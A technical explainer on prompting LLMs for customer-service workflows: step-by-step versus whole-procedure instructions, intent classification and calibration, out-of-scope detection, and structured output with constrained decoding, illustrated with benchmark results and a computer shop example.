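Several benchmarks now test whether models follow a company's written procedures. In *Beyond IVR* (2026), Balaji, Mishra and colleagues compared two ways of instructing a customer-service agent. One agent had the whole procedure in its system prompt, with the branches written as if-then statements. The other got one task at a time, and code chose the next task based on the results.

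There were 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. A conversation scored zero if the agent left out a tool call, added one or changed the order. Otherwise, its score was the share of correct inputs to the tools. GPT-4o averaged 0.564 with the whole procedure and 0.717 with one task at a time, but the difference depended on what happened in the conversation:

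| Situation | GPT-4o, whole procedure | GPT-4o, one task at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer leaves out information | 0.309 | 0.530 |

The chain made no difference when everything worked. When a tool failed or needed information was missing, the agent given the whole procedure often carried on, while the code-driven agent correctly stopped. It would be good to repeat this with current models, since the models tested are old and the researchers work for Observe.AI, which uses the code-driven design in its products.

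Schabert and Peters ran a similar comparison on newer models and a wider range of work, from classifying dangerous goods to registering patients. Across 15,475 trials, they either put the whole procedure in the system prompt or had a server release one step at a time. They counted a model as following the procedure if it used at least half of the expected tools. In the first version of SOP-Bench, agents had completed only 27% or 48% of the tasks on average, depending on their design, but Schabert and Peters used rewritten procedures, so the results aren't directly comparable.

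| Model | Followed the procedure: all at once (%) | Followed the procedure: step by step (%) | Followed it and was correct: all at once (%) | Followed it and was correct: step by step (%) | Change in all correct answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76 | 95 | 61.0 | 67.5 | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86 | 97 | 78.6 | 79.0 | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92 | 99 | 84.8 | 82.0 | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95 | 99 | 85.5 | 83.8 | −3.8 |

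The small model, Ministral, benefited most from step-by-step delivery, apparently because it struggled to work through a long document. The larger models followed the procedure more often but got slightly fewer answers right. Some of the answers they lost had been correct even though the models had skipped required work. In a business-vetting task, each model reached 31% to 49% of its correct answers without following the procedure when given all of it at once. With step-by-step delivery, that share fell to between 0% and 8%.

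The measure is lenient, though, because it requires only half of the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5 followed the procedure slightly less often with step-by-step delivery. The researchers had also used records from the step-by-step runs to correct the procedures, which may have favored that method. Step-by-step delivery cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

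Step-by-step delivery did worst on procedures with many branches. On a video classification procedure, the share of answers that were correct and followed the procedure fell by 21.6 percentage points. The model couldn't look ahead to later steps, and the server, unlike Balaji and colleagues' code, didn't use the results to choose the next step. So a developer who splits up a branching procedure should probably move the branches into code too.

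The order of the branches can also matter. In a customer-service procedure, the condition for escalating a case came before the one for marking it as resolved, and the models escalated cases they shouldn't have. Reversing the two conditions removed most of the disadvantage of step-by-step delivery on that task.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on work that the law regulates. For example, under an American banking rule, a bank that wants written confirmation of an error reported by phone must tell the customer and give an address. An agent can file the dispute correctly and still omit this notice.

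Seven models, including GPT-5.4, each handled 120 such tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other fields. They reached the right outcome in 69% of runs, but only 14% of runs also met all the process requirements. In banking, the figures were 94% and 6%.

A language model judged many of the requirements, and any violation, however minor, failed the run. When an expert reviewed 120 runs, 95% of those the judge had marked as failures did contain a violation. The researchers had used the same runs to refine the judge, so it may be less accurate on others, but the gap is too large for the judge's errors to explain most of it.

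### Describing the process or the outcome

The companies' advice on procedures seems to conflict. Anthropic recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. But it also says that a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" often leads to better reasoning than a plan written by hand, because the model's reasoning often goes beyond what a person would prescribe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, written for an earlier model than GPT-6.2, tells developers to describe the outcome and let the model choose how to reach it. It warns that detailed procedures from older prompts can add noise, narrow the model's search for a solution and make its answers mechanical, but makes an exception where "every step is truly required". Neither company gives measurements to support its advice.

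The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different tasks. A developer can ask whether a correct answer would still be acceptable if the model had reached it another way. It usually would be in debugging or research, where a fixed list of steps may keep a capable model from finding a better method, but not in a bank dispute, where notifying the customer is part of the job.

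By this test, the shop's prompt doesn't need its first four steps. The customer only cares whether the reply is right, so a developer using a current model could try something like this:

```
Answer the customer's question using the product list.

A good reply:
- answers the question that the customer asked
- corrects any false assumption about our products
- mentions only products on the list
- is friendly

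If the list doesn't contain the answer, say so.
```

This version would also have asked for the price difference between the Chromebook and the desktop, which the original reply left out.

If the shop let its assistant issue refunds, the assistant would need a procedure: find the order, check that it belongs to the customer, check the return period, and only then pay. Numbering the steps would make the model more likely to follow them in order, but the results from CXBench suggest that it would sometimes miss a step. The refund software should therefore block the payment until it has a record of both checks. The model could still choose how to explain the decision to the customer.

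## Sorting requests into fixed intent categories

A refund procedure should start only when a customer wants a refund. A developer can leave this check to the model that writes the reply or make it a separate step, as the computer shop does. The prompt for the separate step lists the permitted labels, the model returns one, and code uses it to choose the next prompt or action. Researchers call these labels intents and the task intent classification.

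### The shop's two levels

The shop's prompt, which Kirenz reproduces in full, has four primary categories and 15 secondary ones:

| Primary category | Secondary categories |
|---|---|
| Billing | Explanation for charge; Dispute a charge; Add a payment method; Unsubscribe or upgrade |
| Technical Support | General troubleshooting; Device compatibility; Software updates |
| Account Management | Password reset; Update personal information; Close account; Account security |
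| General Inquiry | Product information; Pricing; Feedback; Speak to a human |

When a customer asked the shop to delete their profile and all their data, GPT-3.5 Turbo returned "Account Management" and "Close account". It labeled a question about flat-screen TVs "General Inquiry" and "Product information".

The code needs a next step for each label. For "Product information", it adds the product list to the next prompt. For "Close account", it could start an identity check, and for "Speak to a human", it could transfer the chat without calling the model again.

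OpenAI's 2023 guide, whose English text appears in the Korean post *OpenAI의 GPT 모범 사례*, uses almost the same categories. When a request is classified as "Troubleshooting", the next prompt tells the model to ask the customer to check the router's cables, then ask for the model number and explain how to restart that router. If this doesn't help, the model outputs a fixed string that requests IT support. If the customer changes the subject, the model confirms that they want to end the troubleshooting chat and classifies the new request. According to the guide, the model may make fewer errors when a prompt contains only the instructions it needs, and shorter prompts cost less.

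The model writes the primary label first, so the probability of a pair is

p(primary, secondary | message) = p(primary | message) × p(secondary | message, primary)

If the model gets the primary label right 96% of the time, and the secondary label right in 96% of those cases, both are right about 92% of the time. The model can also return a pair that doesn't exist, such as "Billing" with "Pricing". Code should check for such pairs, though software can also force the labels to come from the list.

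### Why some labels have a head start

In the simplest case, each label is a single token. *Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) describes how to get the label probabilities from a prompted model. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and the code keeps only the scores of the K labels:

p(label k) = exp(z_k) ÷ (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

Most labels have several tokens, and a label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each factor is at most 1, so a long label can score lower than a short one because of its length rather than the message. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that models favor some labels because of their length, and that older corrections don't account for this because they typically work only on single tokens.

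In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found three other biases in GPT-3. It favored labels that appeared often in the prompt's examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. When it sorted texts into 14 topics, for instance, it predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the topics were equally common. In one test with a small version of GPT-3, reordering four examples raised accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

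Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the bias by running the same prompt with an empty message such as "N/A". Suppose a customer writes "I paid for an update and it won't install", and the model has to choose between two labels:

| | Billing | Technical Support |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given the customer's message | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Probability given an empty message | 0.70 | 0.30 |
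| First row divided by second | 0.79 | 1.50 |
| Rescaled to add up to 1 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

Before calibration the model chooses "Billing", and afterwards it chooses "Technical Support". The switch makes sense because the message lowered the probability of "Billing" from 0.70 to 0.55. Calibration raised the accuracy of GPT-3 and GPT-2 by up to 30 percentage points.

Calibration treats all labels as equally likely before the message arrives. If 70% of the shop's messages were about billing, the model's initial bias toward billing would be correct. The developer would then have to multiply the calibrated scores by the real shares, 0.70 and 0.30, which restores the original scores of 0.55 and 0.45.

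An empty message isn't always neutral either. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether one text follows from another. Putting "N/A" in place of both texts makes them identical, so the model leans towards answering yes.

Many developers can't use the method now because it requires the label probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request token probabilities only with reasoning effort set to "none", which the largest GPT-6 model doesn't support. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI tells developers to leave out the parameters that request token probabilities. The probabilities would probably be less useful with a reasoning model, because once it has written "so this is about billing", the label "Billing" is almost certain to follow, even if the decision was close.

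### The order and wording of the list

The order of the labels still matters for newer models. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate 200 film reviews on a five-point scale, once with 1 as "very negative" and once with 1 as "very positive". Reversing the scale changed between 8.5% of the ratings (GPT-5.4) and 19.5% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick).

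Some ratings change even when the scale isn't reversed, if the software picks tokens with some randomness. In a second test, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 changed 5% of its ratings when it received the same prompt twice and 10% when the scale was reversed. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were 16% and 21%, so most of its changes after the reversal may have been noise. The effect of the order clearly exceeded the noise in six of the ten models.

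The shop might see fewer changes, because "Negative" and "very negative" are harder to tell apart than "Password reset" and "Pricing", and because the reversal changed the meaning of the numbers as well as the order of the list. The team also tried contextual calibration on a small model, Qwen3-8B, but it lowered accuracy by 2.9 points and made the ratings slightly less consistent.

Defining intent labels in detail may make the format of the list matter less. *Prompt Smart, Pay Less* (2025) tested four methods of writing prompts automatically, with hyphens, numbers or letters in front of the labels. Only one method was notably sensitive to the choice of marker, even though the prompt included an instruction to ignore the labels' position. That method's prompts only named the labels, while the others added detailed definitions. The paper suggests this difference as a likely reason, but the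 methods also differed in other ways.

Definitions are most useful when labels overlap. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 small open models with no labeled examples in the prompt. On a set of requests to a voice assistant, the most common error for 21 of the models was labeling requests to play music as questions about music. Models from many companies made this error, so the labels are a more likely cause than the models.

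The shop has the same problem with "Explanation for charge" and "Dispute a charge". A customer who writes "What is this $40 charge? I never ordered anything" fits both. The developer could add this definition:

```
Dispute a charge: the customer says a charge is wrong or wants
the money back, even if they also ask what the charge is for.
```

Before writing definitions, a developer should check whether the categories need different handling. If "Product information" and "Pricing" both lead to a prompt with the same product list, confusing them does no harm and the developer could merge them. "Unsubscribe or upgrade" has the opposite problem, since it groups customers who want to leave with customers who want to spend more.

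Overlap can matter more than the number of labels. Two standard tests show this well: Banking77, which the study of delimiters between examples also used, has 77 intents that are all about banking, while CLINC150 has 150 intents from ten areas, including travel, cooking and small talk. These are the average scores of the models that Ganesh and colleagues tested:

| Test | Number of labels | Average accuracy (%) |
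|---|---|---|
| SNIPS (voice assistant) | 7 | 80.7 |
| Curekart (health supplement shop) | 20 | 36.4 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 38.8 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 46.8 |

The models did better with CLINC150's 150 labels than with the shop's 20. None exceeded 80% on Banking77. The scores are low partly because many of the models are tiny and an answer counted only if it matched the label almost exactly. One small reasoning model scored 0% on the voice-assistant requests because its reasoning used up the 20-token output limit before it reached a label. A developer who sets a low token cap because labels are short could cause the same failure.

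For long lists of labels, *Automatic Labelling with Open-source LLMs using Dynamic Label Schema Integration* (2025) suggests an alternative to putting every label and description in one prompt. A search program ranks the labels by relevance to the message, and the model then answers yes or no for one label at a time until it accepts one. This takes few calls if the right label is near the top, but a message that fits none of 77 labels could take 77 calls.

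### Requests that fit no category

Suppose a customer asks the shop, "Where is my parcel?" None of the 15 secondary categories covers deliveries or returns. The prompt tells the model to classify every message and has no "other" label, so the model will probably choose something like "General Inquiry" and "Product information". The next prompt will then contain a list of laptops and no information about the parcel.

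Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) created CLINC150 to test this in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. The dataset contains 22,500 messages that each belong to one of 150 intents, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing". The out-of-scope requests are hard to spot because they resemble the other messages in style and often in topic.

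BERT, a small language model that Larson and colleagues trained on the labeled messages, was the best at classifying in-scope requests, with about 96% correct. They tried three ways of making it recognize the others:

- With an extra label for out-of-scope requests, it found 40.3% of them after training on 100 examples and 59.2% after training on 250.
- With a confidence threshold, which rejects a message if the best label's probability is too low, it found 52.3%.
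- With a separate first step that only decided whether a message was in scope, it found at most 46.5%, even with 250 examples.

No system scored above 66%. The researchers focused on the requests a system misses because those customers get a completely wrong response, whereas a customer whose valid request is rejected can try again.

Prompted language models can do much better at this. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the CLINC150 labels, including one for out-of-scope requests, but no examples. They compared it with RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, which they trained on CLINC150's 15,250 training messages.

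| | RoBERTa, trained | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompt only |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope requests labeled correctly (%) | 96.0 | 89.2 |
| Out-of-scope requests recognized (%) | 58.1 | 85.6 |
| All requests handled correctly (%) | 89.1 | 88.5 |
| Typical response time (milliseconds) | 2.4 | 981 |

The published scores imply that Claude also wrongly rejected about 160 of the 4,500 in-scope requests as out of scope, compared with about 11 for RoBERTa. The better choice therefore depends partly on how many out-of-scope requests a product receives. With these accuracies, Claude handles more requests correctly than RoBERTa only if more than about 20% are out of scope. The test's share was 18%, close to that threshold, so the two models nearly tied.

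The main advantage of the prompt may be flexibility. When Rodrigues and Vas trained RoBERTa on half of the intents and tested it on the other half, it scored 0%, since it can only produce labels from its training. Claude scored 93.9% after the developer changed only the list of intents. To add a deliveries category, the computer shop needs a few more lines in the prompt and a next step for requests with the new label.

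### "Other", a question or a threshold

The simplest fix for the shop is an "other" label with a definition, such as "the request fits none of the categories above". It adds only a few tokens to the prompt, but the shop will turn away some customers it could have helped. The developer also has to decide what happens to requests with this label. In Google Cloud's *Structure prompts*, a sample assistant answers only questions about past orders and their cost, and sends everything else to a customer service agent. If many of the messages labelled "other" are about parcels, the developer knows that a parcel category is missing.

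Asking the customer works better when a message could fit two labels. A question like "Are you asking what the charge is for, or do you want to dispute it?" usually settles the matter, but answering takes time, and some customers won't reply. The classifier also needs to see the question along with the reply, because an answer like "the second one" makes no sense without it. In *Multi-Intent Recognition in Dialogue Understanding* (2025), adding the assistant's last message to the input improved a trained classifier.

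With a confidence threshold, a classifier passes uncertain cases to another system or a person. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) gives figures for a trained BERT model with eight labels. Its confidence was above 85% for 97.9% of the messages, and 98.2% of those labels were correct. The other 2.1% of messages went to a second classifier. BERT was already 97.3% accurate without a threshold. By these figures, about two thirds of its errors were above the threshold, so the system still acted on them.

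Thresholds work only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and this varies widely between models. Ganesh and colleagues grouped answers with similar confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap was 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.768 for SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, which was often confident and wrong. A developer therefore has to set the threshold separately for each model, using real messages with known labels. If the model doesn't provide probabilities, the developer could run the prompt several times and treat disagreement between the answers as uncertainty, though this multiplies the cost.

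### Several requests in one message

"Please update my address and tell me why you charged me twice" contains two requests, but the shop's prompt calls for one pair of labels. Messages with more than one request are common in some products. *Multi-Intent Spoken Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, reports that about 52% of the utterances in an internal Amazon dataset contained more than one intent.

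When a message contains several intents, the model can return a list of labels and code can handle each one. *Known Intents, New Combinations* (2026) argues that the usual tests make this look easier than it is, because the same combinations of intents appear in training and testing. In tests on new combinations, classifiers that processed the whole message at once lost their lead to one that handled each clause separately. These were trained classifiers, so a prompted model that never saw the training combinations may have less trouble.

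A list of labels still can't show how the requests relate to each other. A customer who writes "Cancel my subscription unless the upgrade is free" has set a condition. Code that receives only the labels might cancel the subscription without checking whether the upgrade is free.

### What a wrong label costs

Suppose the shop's classifier chooses the right route for 92% of messages. The next prompt succeeds 95% of the time after a correct route and 10% of the time after a wrong one, when it happens to have the right information anyway. The overall success rate is

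0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.882

So about 88% of requests succeed, even though the next prompt succeeds 95% of the time on correctly sorted messages. A single prompt with all the instructions would save a call, and it would be the better choice if it succeeded more than 88% of the time.

A developer can raise this figure by improving the classifier or by making wrong routes less harmful, as OpenAI's troubleshooting prompt does by letting the model reclassify a request. If 60% of misrouted requests succeeded instead of 10%, the overall rate would rise to about 92%. To get the same improvement from the classifier alone, the developer would have to cut its error rate from 8% to about 3%.

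A threshold can also help, but it takes up an employee's time. Say the shop sends the 10 least certain of every 100 messages to an employee who handles them all correctly, and 5 of the 8 misrouted messages are among them. About 93 requests then succeed. The employee has to read one message in ten, and half of those would have gone to the right place anyway.

### Categories that set permission to act

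Some newer prompts use categories to control how much a model may do. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* includes a short policy for models that can edit files and run programs:

| Kind of request | What the model may do |
|---|---|
| Answer, explain, review, diagnose or plan | Look at the relevant material and report back, without making changes unless the user also asks for them |
| Change, build or fix | Make the requested local changes and run harmless checks without asking first |
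| Anything that involves writing to outside systems, destructive steps, purchases or a much larger task | Ask for confirmation first |

The model sorts the request while it works, without a separate classification call, so the policy is an instruction that it may misapply. For example, "Why is the checkout page broken?" calls for a diagnosis, but the model might also rewrite the page. OpenAI recommends stating each rule once, because repeating phrases like "ask first" can make the model request approval for safe, expected steps.

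GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask. OpenAI therefore offers a sample prompt that instructs it to treat requests for action beginning with "can you...", "I want to..." or "help me..." as orders to do the work. With this prompt, if a user writes "Can you fix the login page?", the model should fix the page, not just answer "Yes, I can."

The wording alone can't show what a user wants, though. "Can you cancel my order?" is normally a request to cancel it, but "Can you cancel an order after it ships?" is a question about the shop's rules. The sample prompt applies only to requests for action, so the model still has to tell the two apart. OpenAI's companion prompt makes an exception for clearly destructive or irreversible steps. As with refunds, it is safer if the software also requires confirmation.

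### When the model can infer the intent

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 is better at inferring a user's goal, and how much work they want, from context. Developers often don't need to prescribe every step, but they should still state hard limits and say which ambiguities should prompt a question. When the user's intent is unclear, GPT-6.2 may propose a next step and wait. OpenAI suggests telling it to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and carry on instead.

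A model that can do this doesn't need a label to understand a message, and reducing the message to a label can lose important details. The customer who asked the shop to delete their profile and all their data got the label "Close account". Code that acts on the label alone may close the account and keep the data. The shop's second call avoids this by giving the model the original message along with the instructions for its category.

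Cost is also a weaker reason to use categories than it was in 2023. Current models can read much longer prompts, and OpenAI charges less for repeated text that its servers have stored from earlier requests. The computer shop could put its product list, returns policy and troubleshooting steps in one prompt and let the model use the parts relevant to each request.

Models respond partly to how people phrase a request. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) separates the variation in a model's outputs into differences in what users want, differences in how they word it, and remaining uncertainty. If a model understands its users, most of the variation should come from differences in what they want. Among five Llama and Gemma models, the larger ones typically did better, but the gains were uneven and often modest.

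Fixed categories also have uses that don't depend on how well the model understands people. Code can count the labels, so the shop can see how many customers dispute a charge each week. A developer can check the labels against the right answers for a few hundred old messages, which is much easier than judging whole replies. Code can also use the label to limit what the next call can do. If the label is "Product information", that call doesn't need access to the refund software.

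## Asking for a format versus enforcing it

Code that routes requests by category needs a label it can look up. If the model replies "This looks like a billing question" instead of "Billing", the lookup fails even though the category is right. Records with several fields, which developers usually want in JSON, also need to follow an exact format. A developer can ask for the format in the prompt, write the start of the reply for the model, or use software to block every token that would break the format.

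### Asking in the prompt

In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, Verma (2026) tested how well nine models from OpenAI and Anthropic follow a format when asked to in the prompt. Each prompt contained a schema (a formal description of the fields and their permitted values) and asked for JSON only. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 violated the schema or failed one of the extra checks in the code.

The 28% figure includes retries, because the code tried again after each failure, so it isn't the share of questions that went unanswered. The rules were also strict. For example, identifiers had to start with a lowercase letter, so a model that turned a street address into "888_7th_avenue" failed. The models differed widely. Each run needed three valid outputs, and on one set of questions Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 3.04 attempts per run, while Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 7.96.

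The most common failure was JSON inside a markdown code fence (three backticks before and after), which a JSON parser rejects. Code can remove the fence, but only 48.0% of the 681 fenced outputs then passed. Most of the others had text that was too long for its field.

Asking for a format works more reliably when the structure is simple. In *Structure-BiEval*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 open models convert descriptions into data. Fourteen did better with JSON than with XML, and all of them got much worse when the data had more than three levels of nesting.

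### Starting the reply

With prefilling, the developer adds text after the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and the model continues from there. Anthropic's *Best practices for prompt engineering for 2026* gives the example of an opening brace, which makes Claude go straight to the data when it might otherwise begin with "Here's the JSON you requested".

Prefilling fixes only the beginning of the reply, so the model can still misname a field or add a comment after the closing brace. It also prevents the model from reasoning before the prefilled text.

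Since version 4.6, Claude models no longer accept a prefilled last turn and return an error instead. Anthropic says the models now follow instructions well enough that most uses of prefilling are unnecessary. It suggests asking for the structure first, since newer models can reliably match even complex schemas, especially if the code retries after a failure. For classification, it recommends a field with a list of allowed values.

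### Blocking illegal tokens

Constrained decoding enforces a format while the model writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the mechanism, which has these steps:

1. Software converts the schema or list of allowed values into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every permitted output.
2. Before each new token, the software checks how far the output has got in the grammar and looks up which tokens could legally come next.
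3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, picks a token and returns to step 2.

If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, and Z is the total probability of all the legal tokens, the new probability is

p′(v) = p(v) ÷ Z if v is legal, and p′(v) = 0 otherwise.

Suppose a customer asks the computer shop where their parcel is. The model gives a probability of 0.60 to "none of these", 0.25 to "Billing" and 0.15 to "Account", and only the last two are allowed. (For simplicity, each label is one token here.) Z, the total probability of the allowed labels, is 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. Dividing by Z raises "Billing" to 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625 and "Account" to 0.15 ÷ 0.40 = 0.375. Either label is valid but wrong. The code also can't tell from the label that an answer outside the list had a higher probability, which is a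 good reason to include "other" in the list.

If the right answer is on the list, blocking the others can only help, as Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding*. The probability of the whole answer becomes

p′(answer) = p(answer) ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ)

where Z₁ to Zₙ are the totals at each of its n tokens. None of them exceeds 1, so the right answer's probability can't fall. The proof assumes the same prompt and the same reasoning before the answer, and it gives no such guarantee when the grammar also restricts the reasoning.

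However, enforcing a format can raise the probability of a wrong answer far more than that of the right one, because the software looks only one token ahead. Suppose the legal labels are "Account security" and "Billing". For the first word, the model gives 0.70 to "Account" and 0.30 to "Billing". After "Account", it gives 0.90 to "deletion", which isn't a legal continuation, and 0.10 to "security". The model's probability for "Account security" is therefore 0.70 × 0.10, or 0.07. But once the software has picked "Account", it can only continue with "security", so it returns this label 70% of the time. If it compared the complete labels instead, it would return "Account security" only 0.07 ÷ (0.07 + 0.30), or 19%, of the time. Researchers have developed ways to correct this distortion, but for long outputs these are only approximate.

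### What a schema leaves open

A schema for the shop's first four categories might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "reason": {"type": "string"},
    "category": {"enum": ["Billing", "Technical Support",
      "Account Management", "General Inquiry", "Other"]}
  },
  "required": ["reason", "category"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The word "enum" introduces the allowed values. The reason comes first so that it can influence the category. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the company's software puts all required fields before optional ones, so an optional reason would come after the category. The reason should be a short explanation, since a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning may make Claude refuse.

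Even enforced output can break the schema. A refusal takes precedence over it, and a token cap can cut the JSON off. Claude may also return an allowed value with different capitalization, so Anthropic tells developers to ignore case when comparing values. Anthropic's schemas can't limit the length of a text or the size of a number, and no schema can check that a product belongs to the customer's order, so developers still need code for those checks.

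Enforcing a format can also involve asking for it. When a developer turns enforcement on, Anthropic automatically adds a description of the format to the system prompt. OpenAI has a similar enforcement feature, and its advice for GPT-5.5 is to use that feature instead of putting schemas in the prompt where possible.

### Does the format make answers worse?

In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam, Wu and colleagues found that models reasoned less accurately when they had to answer in a format such as JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter requirements reduced accuracy further. Will Kurt of dottxt, a company that makes software for constrained decoding, disputed the result and blamed the prompts and the code that read the answers. Later researchers mostly tried to improve the decoding because they assumed that blocking tokens caused the loss of accuracy.

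*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested that assumption by comparing free-form answers, answers to a prompt that requested a format, and answers to the same prompt with constrained decoding. The difference between the first two shows the effect of requesting a format, and the difference between the last two shows the effect of enforcing it.

The team used four formats (JSON, XML, markdown and LaTeX) and three reasoning tests: 500 competition mathematics problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles. The schemas were simple, with one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. These are the average results of the ten models, with thinking turned off:

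| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Change when requested (points) | Change when requested and enforced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano (API) | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (API) | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
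| Claude Haiku 4.5 (API) | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (API) | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

For the six open models at the top, requesting the format lowered average accuracy from 61.5% to 57.3%, and enforcing it lowered accuracy further to 55.7%. The request therefore caused most of the average loss, though enforcement nearly doubled the loss for OLMo 3 7B. Describing the format in more detail or adding worked examples didn't remove most of the loss.

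The three newer API models did no worse when asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano's large drop under enforcement came from XML, markdown and LaTeX. On the mathematics problems with enforced XML, it scored only 29.5%, often because it wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. With enforced JSON it did about as well as without a format, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had trained the model's structured output mainly on JSON. (For Claude and Grok, they could enforce only JSON.)

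Writing quality also fell when five models had to write in LaTeX. Another language model scored their texts 4.8 to 15.7 points lower. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging made little difference, so the markup alone doesn't explain the lower scores.

These accuracy figures include correct answers from models that ignored the format. If an output didn't parse, the researchers searched its text for the answer. Only 55.7% of the open models' outputs had the requested format without enforcement, compared with 92.2% with it. A developer whose software rejects broken JSON would lose far more from the invalid outputs than from the 1.6-point drop in accuracy.

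This also helps explain why Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding with the same prompts. They counted an answer as wrong if they couldn't extract it in the required format. In one comparison, six Qwen models reasoned freely through a task that required joining the last letters of names, and another model then extracted the answer. Constraining only the extraction raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

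Enforcing a format can still sharply reduce some models' accuracy. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. Enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, but by 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B.

For simply extracting information, enforcing a format looks better than asking for it. In *Lot Machine* (2026), which extracted data from auction catalogs, enforcement slightly improved most models' results. The smallest setups, compressed models running on local computers, produced no valid JSON from the prompt alone. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) found that a grammar for the specific schema beat a general JSON grammar, which beat no enforcement.

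### Format or complicated instructions?

A prompt that requests a format is usually longer and more demanding than one that doesn't, so any harm might come from the extra instructions rather than the format. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, added a matched-prose condition to separate these effects. The JSON prompt asked for an account of the problem, the known values, an approach, steps with checks, and a final answer, and the prose prompt asked for the same things in ordinary text. A third prompt only told the model to think step by step.

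These are the average results of three runs on 100 hard competition mathematics problems:

| Model | Step by step (%) | Detailed prose (%) | Detailed JSON (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Haiku lost 8.0 points with the detailed prose and another 28.2 with JSON, but 49% of its JSON answers hit the cap of 2,048 tokens. With a cap of 8,192, its JSON score rose to 84.0%, higher than its score for detailed prose under the smaller cap. Haiku's result therefore mainly shows the risk of a low token cap. GPT-4o mini is better evidence for an effect of the format itself, since none of its answers hit the cap and raising it hardly helped.

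Fan argues that following a format uses some of a model's limited capacity, so it does harm only when the problem is already hard for that model. On easy school mathematics, JSON changed the four models' scores by at most 4 points. The size of the schema also mattered. GPT-4o mini scored 36.3% with the full schema and 58.3% with only one field for reasoning and one for the answer, which was about the same as without a format. GPT-4o fell to 17.0% with a schema that had room only for the answer, because it no longer wrote out any reasoning.

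The claim that strong models can handle any format is less secure. Sonnet originally scored 93% with the full schema, but only 60% and 63% when Fan later repeated the test. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service, since the other conditions stayed stable, but nobody outside the company can check this. Claude Opus 4.7, an even stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on very hard competition problems, although a difference this small could be due to chance.

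Both studies found that weaker models lose accuracy when they reason and fill in a format at the same time. Newer commercial models had no trouble with simple format requests in Lee and colleagues' tests but sometimes lost accuracy in Fan's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.1 points on mathematics when Lee and colleagues asked for JSON but lost 36.2 in Fan's main test. With Fan's two-field schema, however, it scored 90.3%, slightly better than without a format, so the long schema and the low cap probably explain most of the difference. Fan's study didn't test constrained decoding, so it doesn't show how much harm enforcement does.

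### Reasoning first, format second

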